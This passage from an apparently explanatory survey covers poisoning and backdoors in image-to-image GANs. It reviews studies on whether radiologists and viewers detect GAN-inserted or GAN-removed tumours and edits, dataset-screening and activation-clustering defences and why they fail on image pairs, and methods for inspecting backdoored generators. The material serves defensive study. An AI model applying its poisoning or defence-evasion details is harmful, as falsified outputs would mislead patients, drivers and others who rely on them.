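An output can also contain information that no viewer would notice, even when comparing it with the true target. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) found this in an unpoisoned model. They trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps, so that one generator turned photographs into maps and the other turned maps back into photographs.

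In one photograph, a white roof had a pattern of black dots. The generated map showed the roof as plain grey, but the second generator restored the dots almost exactly. When the researchers increased the map's contrast, they found a faint, fine-grained pattern in areas that had looked empty.

As with the removed tumours, the faint pattern lets CycleGAN satisfy its round-trip penalty, even though an ordinary map leaves out details such as dots on a roof.

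Chu and colleagues then added random noise to the maps. Noise of about 3 levels out of 256 disrupted the reconstruction almost as much as stronger noise did, and ordinary JPEG compression destroyed it. Smoother noise had much less effect, which suggests that most of the hidden information was in the finest detail. The researchers could also make the second generator produce an aerial photograph of their choice from almost any map by making a change to the map that was too small to see.

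CycleGAN's training rewards hiding information in the output image because a second generator has to reconstruct the input from it. Pix2pix has no second generator, so its training lacks this incentive. But an attacker could train pix2pix to add a faint pattern to its outputs by putting that pattern in the target images, as Jiang and colleagues did when they trained noise-removal models to mislead image classifiers.

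## What people notice in experiments

There appear to be no published experiments in which people judged the outputs of a poisoned paired image-to-image GAN, so the evidence about what viewers would miss is indirect. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers used a GAN to add a false detail to a real image. Tests with wholly synthetic images are less relevant because viewers judge whether the whole picture is real, not whether one part of it is accurate.

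People have looked at the outputs of other corrupted generators, but they knew what to look for. In *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026), evaluators were asked whether the attacker's target appeared in pictures from two backdoored text-to-image models. In one test they saw it clearly in 57% of one model's triggered pictures and 64% of the other's, and found no sign of it in 99.6% of ordinary pictures. These figures measure how often the attack worked, not how many people would have noticed anything odd if they hadn't been asked about the target.

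### Added and removed lung cancers

The closest substitute is an attack on lung scans described in *CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019). It used two conditional GANs, both derived from pix2pix, one to add signs of cancer and the other to remove them. In each training pair, the source was a small cube of lung tissue with its centre blanked out, and the target was the complete cube. The first GAN trained only on cubes with large nodules, so it learned to fill every gap with a nodule. The second trained only on cubes with tiny benign nodules, so it learned to fill the gap with healthy-looking tissue. The attack software then pasted the finished cube into a real scan and added noise to hide a slight blur.

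The attacker trained these models openly to alter scans, so nobody had poisoned them. But the altered scans resemble what a poisoned model might produce, since a paired GAN has drawn a plausible false detail in an otherwise faithful image. A poisoned translation model would generate the whole image instead of a cube pasted into a real scan, so a false tumour would probably have the same texture as its surroundings and could be harder to spot.

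Mirsky and colleagues asked three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, to each make ordinary diagnoses from 80 complete scans. The researchers had added cancer to 30 of these and removed it from another 30, but did not mention tampering. The radiologists were careful, spending about ten minutes on each scan, and were right in 59 of their 60 readings of untouched scans.

Mirsky and colleagues then explained the attack to the radiologists and asked them to identify real, fake and removed nodules in 20 more scans. The table shows how often the radiologists still reached the diagnosis the attacker wanted.

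| | No mention of tampering | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer added | 99% | 60% |
| Cancer removed | 94% | 87% |

These percentages come from the paper's introduction. Its results section gives 70% and 90% for the warned trial, which are the averages that would result from adding a cancer-screening AI as a fourth reader and counting it as wrong every time. In the detailed counts for the unwarned trial, the figure for removed cancers is 81 of 90 readings, or 90%, not 94%. Each figure for the warned trial is based on only 15 readings, so the small drop for removed cancers means little, but the drop from 99% to 60% for added cancers is too large to dismiss.

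The warning probably helped with added cancers because radiologists had a nodule to examine, whereas a removed nodule leaves only ordinary-looking tissue. The warned radiologists correctly marked 2 places where a nodule had been and wrongly marked 5 where there had never been one. Their judgements were right 61% of the time for added cancers and 39% for removed ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

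In the trial without a warning, only one of the three radiologists reported anything odd, which was some noise where a nodule had been. After the warning, the same radiologist recognised a pattern that gave away several fakes. Mirsky and colleagues argue that adding more radiologists would probably not change the results, because the three agreed closely in their diagnoses. But that agreement is weak evidence of how other radiologists would respond to a warning, since these three already differed in what they noticed.

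Cruder fakes were easy to catch. Mirsky and colleagues made some without a GAN, using software to copy real nodules from one patient's scan and paste them into another's. They showed ten of these scans and ten genuine ones to the radiologist who had noticed the pattern. The radiologist identified all ten fakes but also called three genuine scans fake. The pasted nodules had cut-off airways, mismatched noise and misaligned edges.

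The traffic lights that Ding and colleagues pasted into their training images may have had similar faults, which someone checking the dataset might notice.

### Telling a synthetic scan from a real one

The evidence from heart scans is less relevant. In *Using a Visual Turing Test to Evaluate the Realism* (Higaki, Kawada and colleagues, 2022), nine cardiologists looked at ten colour maps of blood flow in the heart muscle, one at a time, and judged whether each was real or fake. A GAN had made the fakes from random noise, so they did not show any patient. The cardiologists averaged almost 16 years of experience, and none of them knew what a GAN was.

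Nine people judged ten images each and were right 61.1% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. The difference was not statistically significant, but this doesn't show that they were guessing. With so small a sample, the result is compatible with a true accuracy between about 45% and 78%.

Six months later, the cardiologists took the test again after learning that the fakes were slightly blurred in colour. Their accuracy rose to 80.0%, which was clearly better than guessing. Some of the gain could have come from practice, because no comparison group repeated the test without the clue. The blur was also a flaw of one simple GAN that produced images only 64 pixels wide. Higaki and colleagues expect fakes from a more modern model would have been harder to identify.

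The fakes scored as more natural than the real maps on BRISQUE, an automatic measure meant to predict how natural an image looks to people. Yet cardiologists who knew about the blur could usually tell the fakes from the real maps. Like LPIPS, BRISQUE is a poor substitute for human viewers.

A hospital that uses a translation model already knows that every output is synthetic. Its doctors need to know whether a tumour in the output is also in the patient. A doctor who is excellent at recognising synthetic scans could still accept a false tumour, and a doctor doesn't have to recognise a scan as synthetic to read it correctly.

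A study of altered mammograms is closer to this problem. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, used GAN-trained generators that took a real mammogram and returned a version with cancerous tissue added or removed. Five breast-imaging radiologists judged 436 images, half of them altered, as real, not real or unsure. They were not told how many were fake, but they could infer from the question that some might be.

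The radiologists then studied 100 examples, each showing the real image, the altered one and the difference between them side by side. Afterwards they judged 440 new images, again half of them altered. The table shows the share of images each radiologist judged correctly before and after this training. Random guessing would give about 50% in every column.

| Years of experience | Altered images, before → after | Real images, before → after | All images, before → after |
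|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 29% → 30% | 94% → 85% | 61% → 58% |
| 13 | 51% → 65% | 65% → 49% | 58% → 57% |
| 12 | 35% → 51% | 100% → 97% | 67% → 75% |
| 7 | 71% → 70% | 94% → 95% | 82% → 82% |
| Under 1 | 44% → 27% | 61% → 65% | 53% → 46% |

Average accuracy over all images was 64% before and after the training, though Zhou and colleagues conclude that the training showed promise. The radiologist with 13 years of experience identified more fakes afterwards mainly because she called more images fake, including real ones. Only the radiologist with 12 years of experience became clearly more accurate overall.

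People who suspect fakes can also mistake real images for them. In an earlier session, Zhou and colleagues showed the five radiologists 100 real mammograms without telling them whether any were fake. The radiologists accepted between 53% and 92% of them as real. Taking longer didn't reliably help, since the two who spent the most time on the mixed sets were the least accurate.

Before the training, the radiologists identified an average of 46% of the images with added cancer and 43% of those with cancer removed. This gap is much smaller than the one between added and removed nodules in the lung-scan trial where participants were warned, though only 38 images had cancer removed.

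The radiologists did not have to point out what was false or make a diagnosis. One of them could have rejected an altered mammogram because its texture looked odd, without noticing the false tumour. The scores therefore can't show how often a false detail would have misled them.

### Edited photographs

Much larger experiments have used ordinary photographs. *Human Detection of Machine-Manipulated Media* describes Deep Angel, a website whose software removed people and objects from photographs and used a GAN to fill in the background. From August 2018 to May 2019, visitors saw an altered photograph beside an unaltered one of a different scene and chose which one had something removed, and the website then revealed the answer.

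Visitors from about 16,500 internet addresses made 242,216 guesses and were right 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Among those who saw at least ten altered images, accuracy rose from 78% on the first to 88% on the tenth. Ten rounds took an average of 74 seconds. For edits that an outside rater judged to be high quality, accuracy rose from 75% to 83%.

This is the strongest evidence that practice helps. The images appeared in random order, so later images weren't easier by design. But the altered photographs came from visitors and the unaltered ones from a research collection, so some people may have learned to tell the two collections apart.

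Practice may have helped the website's visitors more than the radiologists because visitors got feedback on each answer, while the radiologists studied their examples without explanation or feedback. Many of the website's edits were also easy to see, and the changes to the mammograms may have left fewer consistent clues.

Comparing two photographs is also easier than judging one. A common way to put such tests on the same scale is to calculate *d′*, which measures how well a viewer separates edited images from real ones:

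$$d'=z(H)-z(F)$$

*H* is the share of edited images that the viewer calls edited, and *F* is the share of real images that the viewer wrongly calls edited. The function *z* converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Guessing gives a *d′* of 0. For a viewer who does not favour either answer, the expected accuracy is

$$\text{Two images: }\ \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt2}\right)\qquad\text{One image: }\ \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{2}\right)$$

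where Φ is the reverse of *z*. An accuracy of 78% on Deep Angel's pairs gives a *d′* of about 1.1, which corresponds to 71% on single images. The later accuracy of 88% corresponds to about 80%.

*AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) reports a more recent test, in which 153 people from ten countries viewed single photographs and judged whether each was real or AI-edited. They correctly identified 71.6% of the real photographs and 63.8% of the edited ones, which gives a *d′* of 0.92. That is slightly lower than beginners scored on Deep Angel, although the images and editing tools were different.

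The experiment also included edits without the faint traces that editing software normally leaves in the background. People identified only 56.2% of these edits, and *d′* fell to 0.73. With the other edits, they had apparently relied partly on traces outside the edited area, even though these are supposed to be imperceptible.

An image-to-image translation model generates the entire output, so its faint traces would surround a correct traffic light as well as a false one. A viewer might be able to tell from these traces that software had made the picture, but not that the light was the wrong colour.

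Finding the edited part of an image is harder than telling that the image was edited. In *SAGI* (2025), people judged whether AI had edited an image and marked where. They judged correctly 69% of the time, but the overlap between the area they marked and the edited area was only 15% of the total area the two covered. If the two areas were the same size, only about a quarter of each would overlap the other.

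Accuracy fell to 35% on images that the researchers' software had classed as deceptive. On other edited images, accuracy was 74% and the location score was 0.40. Overall accuracy therefore depends heavily on which edits the researchers include.

A viewer can miss an edit because they never look at it, or because they look at it and accept it as real. *Attention Capture Is Not Detection* (2026) describes an experiment designed to distinguish these two failures. A webcam tracked the gaze of 59 people while they viewed 60 photographs and judged whether AI had modified each one. Each photograph had an unedited version and four edited ones, in which the change was either small or large and either plausible or implausible. People might notice an implausible object only because the software had drawn it badly, so the researchers had GPT-4o check the edits for visible flaws.

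Ding and colleagues hid altered objects in their training images and relied on people not looking at those objects. Tracking gaze with a webcam is less precise than using a laboratory eye tracker, so it is better suited to large edits than to a light a few pixels wide.

Neither Deep Angel's visitors nor the 153 people in the 2026 test could compare an edited photograph with its original before answering. Their results therefore don't show how many people would notice a changed traffic light if they could see the rainy input beside the output.

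### Inspecting training images

Checking a dataset is a different task from using a finished model. People who check a dataset can reject an image just because it looks odd, and they have reason to look for tampering.

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Branding Attack*, tested whether people notice altered pictures in training data for text-to-image diffusion models. They used a diffusion model to blend a company logo into existing pictures, for example on a backpack. Each evaluator saw 25 altered and 25 original pictures, one at a time, and decided whether to accept each for training. The instructions warned that some of the pictures had been manipulated.

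Jang and colleagues report that the evaluators flagged few of the altered pictures as manipulated but easily caught logos that software had pasted in at random places. This fits the lung-scan study, in which a radiologist recognised every crudely pasted nodule. Evaluators in Jang's study could flag as many pictures as they liked, so the task had no fixed chance level, and the fairest baseline is how often they flagged the originals.

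The selection of pictures favoured the attack. Jang and colleagues left out pictures in which the logo repeatedly failed to blend in, and they chose complex scenes over plain ones for their larger dataset. Showing the pictures one at a time may also have helped hide the logo, since an evaluator who saw all 25 altered pictures together might have noticed the same symbol in each.

People could usually see the logos when they knew what to look for. In a separate test, Jang and colleagues showed people a picture of the logo and asked whether it appeared in outputs of the poisoned model. Detection software had already found the logo in these outputs, and people agreed with the software 85% of the time. A specific description of what to look for may therefore help far more than a general warning, but the two tests used different pictures, so comparing their results doesn't measure the difference.

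A warning did not help people find much fainter changes. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026), researchers told 20 people what backdoor triggers usually look like, then showed them groups of five images and asked which one was poisoned. The participants did no better than the 20% expected from guessing.

This is good evidence that people can miss a faint trigger even when they expect one and have clean images for comparison. It supports *BadSR*'s claim that its own trigger is almost imperceptible, though the two triggers differ. It has little bearing on whether people would miss a visible change, such as a green light in place of a red one.

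The evidence from another attack on GAN training data is much weaker. *Resilience of GANs against Adversarial Attacks* (Rudavskyy and Miri, 2022) describes the Monkey-Wrench Attack, which replaced 10% or 20% of a GAN's training images with decoys to make its outputs worse. The GANs generated handwritten digits or pictures of clothing and were not trained on paired images.

Some decoys were real images covered with patterned noise, in which the digit or garment was still recognisable. Others came from a GAN that had barely begun training, and these often showed no recognisable object. Rudavskyy and Miri concluded that the unrecognisable decoys were easier to conceal, but they based this on their own example pictures and did not test it with other viewers.

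They also aimed to conceal the attacker's intent more than the images themselves. They argue that an operator might notice these strange pictures but blame a technical fault. Even without suspecting an attack, an operator who deleted every picture that didn't look like a digit would remove many of the decoys.

Rudavskyy and Miri found that a statistically significant worsening in FID, a measure of image quality, could be too small to see in the generated pictures. They therefore set a stricter standard for counting an attack as successful.

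Even if people miss most altered images, they may still discover an attack. In the rain-removal experiment, Ding and colleagues altered at most 70 of 1,119 pairs. Suppose an inspector has a 5% chance of noticing each altered pair, independently of the others. The chance of noticing at least one is

$$1-0.95^{70}\approx 97\%$$

This helps only if the inspector flags altered pairs more often than clean ones. If the inspector also flagged 5% of the 1,049 clean pairs, the flagged set would contain about 52 clean pairs and three or four altered ones, with nothing to distinguish them.

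Someone inspecting paired data can compare each source image with its target, which the people in these tests could not do. Nobody appears to have measured how often people would catch a changed traffic light by making this comparison.

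## Finding altered pairs before training

Software can compare the two halves of every pair in a dataset, which would take a person far too long, but it needs a rule for what counts as wrong. In a classifier's training data, a picture of a stop sign labelled "speed limit" contradicts its label. Image pairs have no class labels, so a check has to look for other signs of tampering:

- The two halves disagree in a way that the intended translation does not explain.
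- The pair is unlike the others in the dataset.
- Nobody can confirm where the pair came from.

The table shows how these signs apply to an inserted traffic light, a target image altered as slightly as those in *BadSR*, and a selection of genuine pairs that leaves out tumours.

| Sign | Inserted light, red in the source and green in the target | Slightly altered target | Skewed selection |
|---|---|---|---|
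| Halves disagree | Yes, in one small area | Yes, but ordinary differences may hide it | No |
| Unlike the others | Perhaps, if the light has hard edges or appears in many pairs | Perhaps, if the alterations share a pattern | No single pair is unusual, though the totals may be |
| Origin unconfirmed | Yes, if a record from before the change exists | Yes, if a record from before the change exists | Only if a record lists the pairs left out |

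### Comparing the two halves

The comparison can be almost exact in super-resolution, because researchers often make each source by shrinking its target. A checker can shrink the target again in the same way and subtract the source. In a clean pair, the two should differ only by rounding error, so even a tiny light that is red in one image and green in the other would stand out.

The altered targets in *BadSR* differ from the originals by about 9 grey levels. Shrinking an image to a quarter of its width averages roughly 16 pixels into one. If the changes to neighbouring pixels were independent, this would cut the difference to about 2 levels, which is still more than rounding error. The trigger in the source would add to the mismatch between the source and the shrunken target. An attacker who expected this comparison could confine the target's changes to fine detail that disappears when the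 image shrinks, but would still have to hide the trigger.

Rain-removal and staining pairs are harder to check because the two images come from separate photographs or scans. Even unaltered rain-removal pairs differ because of raindrops, camera movement and changing daylight. A place where the outlines match but the colours do not may be a sign of alteration, since a raindrop usually distorts both. Staining pairs often show neighbouring slices of tissue with different cells, and these differences would probably hide a slight alteration.

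Nobody appears to have published a test of a detector that compares the two halves of poisoned translation pairs. However, developers of image-editing models already screen pairs on a large scale. Each of their training examples has a source image, a target image and a written instruction, such as "remove the car", that defines the intended change. In *Visual Autoregressive Modeling for Instruction-Guided Image Editing* (2025), a vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, described the difference between the two images and checked that it matched the instruction and included no other changes. The researchers discarded about 1 million examples this way. The *FireRed-Image-Edit-1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar screening of over 100 million examples.

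These filters look for poor edits, and the researchers did not test them on deliberate poison. If the instruction for rain removal were "remove the raindrops and change nothing else", a pair that changed a red light to green would violate it, but the filter would catch this only if its model noticed the light. *EditCaption* (2026) found that vision-language models make systematic errors in orientation, viewpoint and fine detail when they describe the difference between two images, even if they describe single images well.

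*VINS-120K* (2026) relies less on the model's judgement. Its software outlines the object that should change, then measures how much the pixels outside that outline differ between the two images. This method would suit a dataset in which only one region should change. It would be less useful for rain removal, where drops may cover much of the picture, and useless for staining, where every pixel should change.

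### Looking for unusual pairs

*The Alignment Illusion* (2025) reports one of the few tests of outlier detection on poisoned image pairs, but the test used preference pairs, which developers use to teach text-to-image models what people like. Each pair consists of two pictures made from the same prompt, with one marked as better. Two standard outlier detectors, applied to the difference between the two pictures' features, scored AUCs of 0.53 and 0.39, where guessing would score 0.5.

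The best detector examined only the preferred picture and scored 0.81. With its threshold set to flag 5% of clean pairs, it found 24% of the poisoned ones. In a set of 1,000 pairs with 60 poisoned, it would flag about 14 poisoned pairs and 47 clean ones. Translation pairs might be easier to check because both halves should show the same scene, whereas two pictures made from one prompt can legitimately differ in many ways.

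A detector that looks for rare pairs can also flag the wrong ones. In the earlier example, an attacker turned a red light green in 60 pairs, and only 10 clean pairs showed a red light. Because the light turns green in most of these 70 pairs, a detector that compared them all might flag the 10 clean pairs as unusual.

Finding a skewed selection requires examining the whole dataset. Mohus and colleagues rank attacks by what information about the clean data a very simple detector would need to catch them. Deleting tumour pairs reduces the number of pairs. Replacing them with healthy pairs keeps the number the same but makes tumours rarer. The attack that links two features, such as high cheekbones and being male, changes neither the number of pairs nor how common each feature is, so the detector would need data on how often each combination of two features occurs.

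Checking every combination of features soon becomes difficult. A dataset with 40 labelled features has 780 pairs, and testing each one at the usual 5% significance level would flag about 39 by chance. The attacker could also use a feature that nobody has labelled.

Someone using a new public dataset has no clean version from which to get these figures. A hospital could compare the share of tumour scans in the dataset with the share in its own records, but a difference would not prove tampering. As *Counter-adversarial training data distribution validation* points out, the make-up of training data can also change naturally over time. The hospital may have started to treat more cancer patients.

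### Activation clustering

The best-documented attempt to find poisoned image pairs used a method designed for classifiers. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, introduced the method, which needs a trial training run but no trusted data. It works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on the whole dataset, including any poisoned images.
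2. Run each training image through the classifier and record the activations of its last hidden layer, which are the numbers it computes just before it chooses a class.
3. Separate the images by class.
4. Within each class, compress every image's activations to 10 numbers.
5. Divide the class into two clusters of images with similar numbers, using an algorithm called k-means.
6. Decide whether either cluster is poisoned.

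The last step is necessary because k-means always produces two clusters, even if every image is clean. Chen and colleagues found that clean classes tended to split roughly in half, while a class with 15% poison usually split 85 to 15. Relative size is therefore a quick test, but some clean classes split 70 to 30. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (2026) flags the smaller cluster if it contains no more than 35% of the class, so it would wrongly flag a clean class that split 70 to 30.

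A slower but more reliable test is to train a new classifier without the suspect cluster and use it to classify the images in that cluster. If it classifies most of the images labelled "speed limit" as stop signs, the cluster is probably poisoned.

In the original tests, Chen and colleagues poisoned 10% of a dataset of handwritten digits. Clustering the classifier's activations separated clean from poisoned images with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. Activations work better because the classifier uses different features to assign the same label to clean and poisoned images. For example, it identifies a genuine speed-limit sign by its usual features, but it labels a poisoned stop sign as a speed-limit sign when it detects the features of a stop sign plus the trigger.

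Later attacks on classifiers have shown the limits of activation clustering. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that clean and poisoned images are hard to separate when the trigger is subtle, such as a single changed pixel. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, tested the method on four backdoor attacks that left the labels correct. Removing the images it flagged cut one attack's success rate from 91% to 4%, but the other three still succeeded 89 to 94% of the time, almost as often as with no defence.

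### Why it failed on image pairs

In 2019, Ding and colleagues tried activation clustering on their own poisoned pairs. On average, each of the two clusters contained about half of the poisoned pairs, so the method did not isolate them. They also plotted the activations in two ways and found it hard to distinguish the poisoned pairs from the normal ones.

The paper does not report how large the clusters were. Suppose 160 of 800 pairs are poisoned and each cluster receives 80. If each cluster contains 400 pairs, both are 20% poisoned, like the whole dataset, and deleting either would leave the poisoning rate unchanged. If one contains only 200 pairs, it is 40% poisoned, which would be a weak but useful clue. The plots suggest that there was little to find, but an equal split of the poisoned pairs does not prove it.

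The method also needed 40 GB of memory for 800 pairs, or about 50 MB per pair. That is enough to store roughly 12.5 million numbers at the usual precision, while ResNet-18, a common classifier, summarises an image in 512 numbers. Ding and colleagues do not name the model they used for this test, although the training set for RCAN, their super-resolution model, also has 800 pairs.

They attribute the failure to a difference between classifiers and translation models. To change a classifier's answer, a backdoor has to strongly alter the last few layers, whose activations are compact, meaningful and have little noise. A translation model has to reproduce the whole picture, including the road, the sky and the buildings as well as the false light, and in the super-resolution attack the light covered only about 0.04% of an altered image. The two clusters may therefore reflect a larger difference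 between images, such as that between city scenes and landscapes.

Ding and colleagues also put the light in a different place in each pair. A classifier's last hidden layer usually discards most information about position, but an image generator has to keep it. The light would therefore affect different activations in each picture, and k-means would find no common pattern.

Activation clustering may also miss attacks that have no trigger. The generator receives only the source image, so it may process a red light the same way whether the light's target is red or green. Only the targets differ, and clustering the generator's activations leaves them out. A version for pairs might cluster small patches, using both the activations and the difference between the model's output and the target. It would also need a replacement for class labels, such as groups of patches that show similar objects.

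### Training on random crops

Ding and colleagues propose training the model on small random crops instead of whole images, a defence that does not require the developer to identify the altered pairs. The model can still learn from crops because translation usually depends more on local appearance than on the meaning of the whole scene. Most crops from an altered picture would miss the false object, so the attacker would have to alter more pairs. If the developer favoured crops near the centre, the attacker could no longer rely on objects hidden at the edges.

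Random cropping makes the model see the false change less often, but it doesn't make the change less consistent. A random crop 48 pixels wide from a picture of 500 by 350 pixels would contain the whole of a light 10 pixels wide only about once in 90 times, but crops would miss unaltered red lights just as often. If 86% of the red lights in the dataset turn green, about 86% of those in the crops will too, so L1 loss will still favour green.

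Cropping should be more effective against a trigger. If the crop leaves out the trigger pattern, the training pair shows a red light turning green with no pattern present, which contradicts the examples in which a light without the pattern stays red. To avoid this, the attacker has to put the pattern close to the light, where Ding and colleagues expect a checker to find it more easily.

They acknowledge that cropping cannot stop the attack completely. In preliminary tests, they could still poison some models without adding much more altered data, though they give no figures. They also suggest flipping images and swapping colour channels. Swapping red and green in both halves of a clean pair would turn a green light into a red one that stays red, which could supply the missing correct examples. Swapping colours would not suit tasks such as colouring photographs, where the model has to learn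 the true colours.

Reducing the quality of the source images before training can also disrupt a trigger without finding it. *BadSR* reduced the number of brightness levels in every source image, and the attack still succeeded at least 70% of the time on each of the five models. JPEG compression weakened the attack gradually, with a marked drop for ESRGAN, but heavy compression would also harm the normal training data. Neither treatment changed the altered targets.

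### Screening images with a discriminator

A GAN's discriminator scores how real an image looks, so it might be useful for checking a dataset. *Dirty and Clean-Label attack detection using GAN discriminators* (Smutny, 2025) tested this on small images of handwritten digits. Smutny trained a separate discriminator for each digit on 1,000 clean examples, then used its confidence score to decide whether a new image belonged.

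Most of the discriminators scored their own digit higher than most other digits, so they could catch many mislabelled images. But the discriminator for 4 scored images of 1 and 9 above genuine 4s, so it would have missed those mislabelled as 4s.

In another test, Smutny added a pattern to correctly labelled digits. The discriminators flagged every altered image once the pattern's strength reached 0.2 to 0.3. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a strength of 0.2 is about 51 grey levels out of 255, far more than the typical change of 9 levels in the *BadSR* targets. Smutny set the threshold at the average score for clean images. If the scores were spread evenly around that average, about half of the clean images would fall below it and need review. He accepts these false alarms in order to miss fewer poisoned images, and recommends the method only as a first filter.

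His discriminators received one image at a time. A discriminator used this way would miss a pair with a red light in the source and a green light in the target, because each image looks realistic on its own. To catch such pairs in translation data, it would have to receive both images, as the discriminator in pix2pix does, and train on trusted pairs. If it trained on the poisoned set, it would learn to accept the altered pairs.

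A pix2pix discriminator might miss altered pairs even if it was trained only on trusted ones, because it learns to reject the generator's mistakes, and the generator may never produce a wrong traffic light during training. A developer could also train the discriminator to reject deliberately mismatched pairs, but would have to think of the right kinds of mismatch. The developer should also check the lowest score for any patch, because an average over the whole image could hide a small false object. These methods would not detect a skewed selection of pairs, since every pair in it is genuine.

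### Comparing data with verified examples

Han and colleagues assume that an expert has already checked a few images and confirmed some as clean and some as poisoned. Their method, SAGE, then estimates whether each remaining image is poisoned by how closely it resembles the verified ones:

$$\hat g_i=\frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}\,g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}}$$

Here *sᵢⱼ* is the similarity between the features of image *i* and those of verified image *j*, and *gⱼ* is 1 if the verified image is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The setting *τ* controls how much more the closest matches count. SAGE removes an image if the result is at least 0.5. The network that extracts the features trains on a separate dataset, so the small verified set is needed only for comparison.

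They tested SAGE on two image-classification datasets. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, they used 20 verified clean images, two from each class, and two verified poisoned ones. For three attacks that changed images slightly without adding a trigger, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average. It removed no more than 2% of the training set, although between a third and a half of the removed images were clean. On Tiny ImageNet, it found 126 of 250 poisoned images and cut the attack's success rate from 30% to 10%.

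SAGE was less reliable against backdoors with a trigger. One attack's success rate fell from 91% to 13%, but another's fell only from 94% to 46%. Han and colleagues also warn that SAGE may work less well on images unlike its training photographs, such as medical scans, and that an attacker could make the poisoned images less alike.

To use SAGE on pairs, a developer would need features that describe how the target differs from the source. Features of the whole picture might miss a small light, so the developer would probably have to compare patches. The verified clean pairs would also have to cover every common kind of scene. In the CIFAR-10 tests, SAGE removed several times as many clean images when the verified clean examples came from random classes instead of covering every class equally. An expert would first have to find at least one altered pair, which is impossible if the data was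 skewed only by the selection of pairs.

A newer method needs no images already known to be poisoned. In *SCR*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximated each new image's features as a mixture of features from 30 clean reference images per class. They then looked for images whose approximation errors pointed in the same direction, as a shared trigger might cause. Across twelve attacks on classifiers, the method found over 99.5% of poisoned images on average and flagged fewer than 2% of clean ones. It needs class labels to choose the references and to find the class the attacker targeted. To work on image pairs, it would have to choose references with similar source images and examine the approximation errors for the target images.

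Any such method depends on its references being correct. Han and colleagues cite earlier work in which one poisoned image among 100 supposedly clean ones made a detector perform worse than chance. A poisoned pair could easily end up among the references if an inspector checked each half separately and approved two realistic pictures that contradicted each other.

### File hashes and signed records

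A cryptographic hash is a short code that software computes from every byte of a file. Even a slight change to an image, such as repainting one traffic light or altering a detail in a target, changes the code. If a company recorded the hashes when it collected its images, it could recompute them just before training and compare the two sets to detect any later change, even one that is hard to see.

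Checking images against their original hashes would stop some practical attacks. Han and colleagues cite research by Carlini and others, who showed that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of a huge web dataset by buying expired domains that it linked to. The attacker could then have replaced the images at those addresses. A user who had the original hashes could reject the replacements.

For paired data, a record of file hashes must also list which source belongs with which target. Otherwise, an attacker could swap the targets of two pairs, and all four images would still have the correct hashes. A complete list of pairs would also reveal any that someone had added or deleted since it was made.

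An attacker who can change the images may also be able to change the list. To guard against this, the publisher can add a digital signature to the list using a secret key. Anyone can then use the matching public key to check that the list has not changed since. If a camera or scanner signs each image when recording it, the signature can also show which device the file came from.

Legitimate processing complicates these checks because cropping, aligning or compressing an image changes its hash, and most paired datasets need at least one of these steps. A publisher could keep the signed originals and release the processing software, so a user could repeat the steps and compare the results. This would expose a light someone pasted in during processing, as long as the software gave exactly the same output each time.

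None of these records can show that an original pair was honest. A malicious publisher can alter the pairs before signing them. An insider can photograph a junction while the light is red and again after it turns green, and the camera would sign both photographs. A hospital can sign a complete list of the pairs it released without mentioning the tumour scans it left out.

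## Testing a trained model and its outputs

A company that downloads a finished rain-removal model has no training pairs to check, and a developer who did check the pairs may have missed some altered ones. Both can still test the model itself or examine what it produces. They might have any of three aims:

- to find out whether the model is poisoned, so that nobody uses it
- to find out whether a particular output is false, so that nobody acts on it
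- to remove the false behaviour, even if nobody knows whether it is there.

A method can achieve one of these aims and fail at the others. Retraining may remove a backdoor that nobody detected, and a check on outputs may catch a false green light that poisoning didn't cause. Researchers often call all such methods defences and judge them together. For example, Ding and colleagues conclude that existing defences cannot effectively detect their attack, but one of the two they tried, fine-pruning, is meant to remove behaviour, not detect it.

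### Inspecting the model

Rawat, Levacher and Sinn (2021), in *The Devil is in the GAN*, tested ways to find a backdoor in a GAN that makes pictures from random numbers. The attacker is a supplier who builds or retrains the GAN so that one particular set of numbers, the trigger, produces a chosen picture. In most of the tests this was a cartoon of a devil's face. They describe three kinds of inspection:

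- A static inspection examines the model's design and stored weights without running it. Warning signs include a second path through the network, blocks of zeros that separate some neurons from the rest, and many more neurons than the task needs.
- A dynamic inspection runs the model and looks for neurons that stay inactive on ordinary inputs, or for outputs that change sharply after a tiny change to the input or the weights.
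- An output inspection looks for strange pictures. The tester can generate a large number at random, or use optimisation to search for an input that produces a suspected picture.

The table shows how close the two output inspections came to the devil's face, in squared pixel distance. A value near zero means the tester found the face.

| Generator | Digits, best of 1 million random outputs | Digits, search | Small photographs, best of 1 million random outputs | Small photographs, search |
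|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1,820 | 821 | 1,078 | 263 |
| Attack by Salem and colleagues | 1,824 | 0.08 | 337 | 0.22 |
| Trained from scratch with the backdoor | 882 | 0.10 | 857 | 0.51 |
| Clean model retrained | 1,814 | 0.002 | 1,069 | 0.002 |
| Clean model with neurons added | 1,814 | 816 | 1,078 | 363 |

None of a million random pictures resembled the devil's face. Rawat and colleagues explain why with a simple case. Suppose a GAN takes 128 random numbers, each equally likely to be positive or negative, and produces the hidden picture whenever all of them are positive. The chance of that is 1 in 2¹²⁸, or about 3 in 10³⁹, so no realistic amount of sampling would reveal the picture.

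The search found the face in three of the four attacks, but only because the tester had set that face as the target. A real tester would have to guess what the attacker had hidden.

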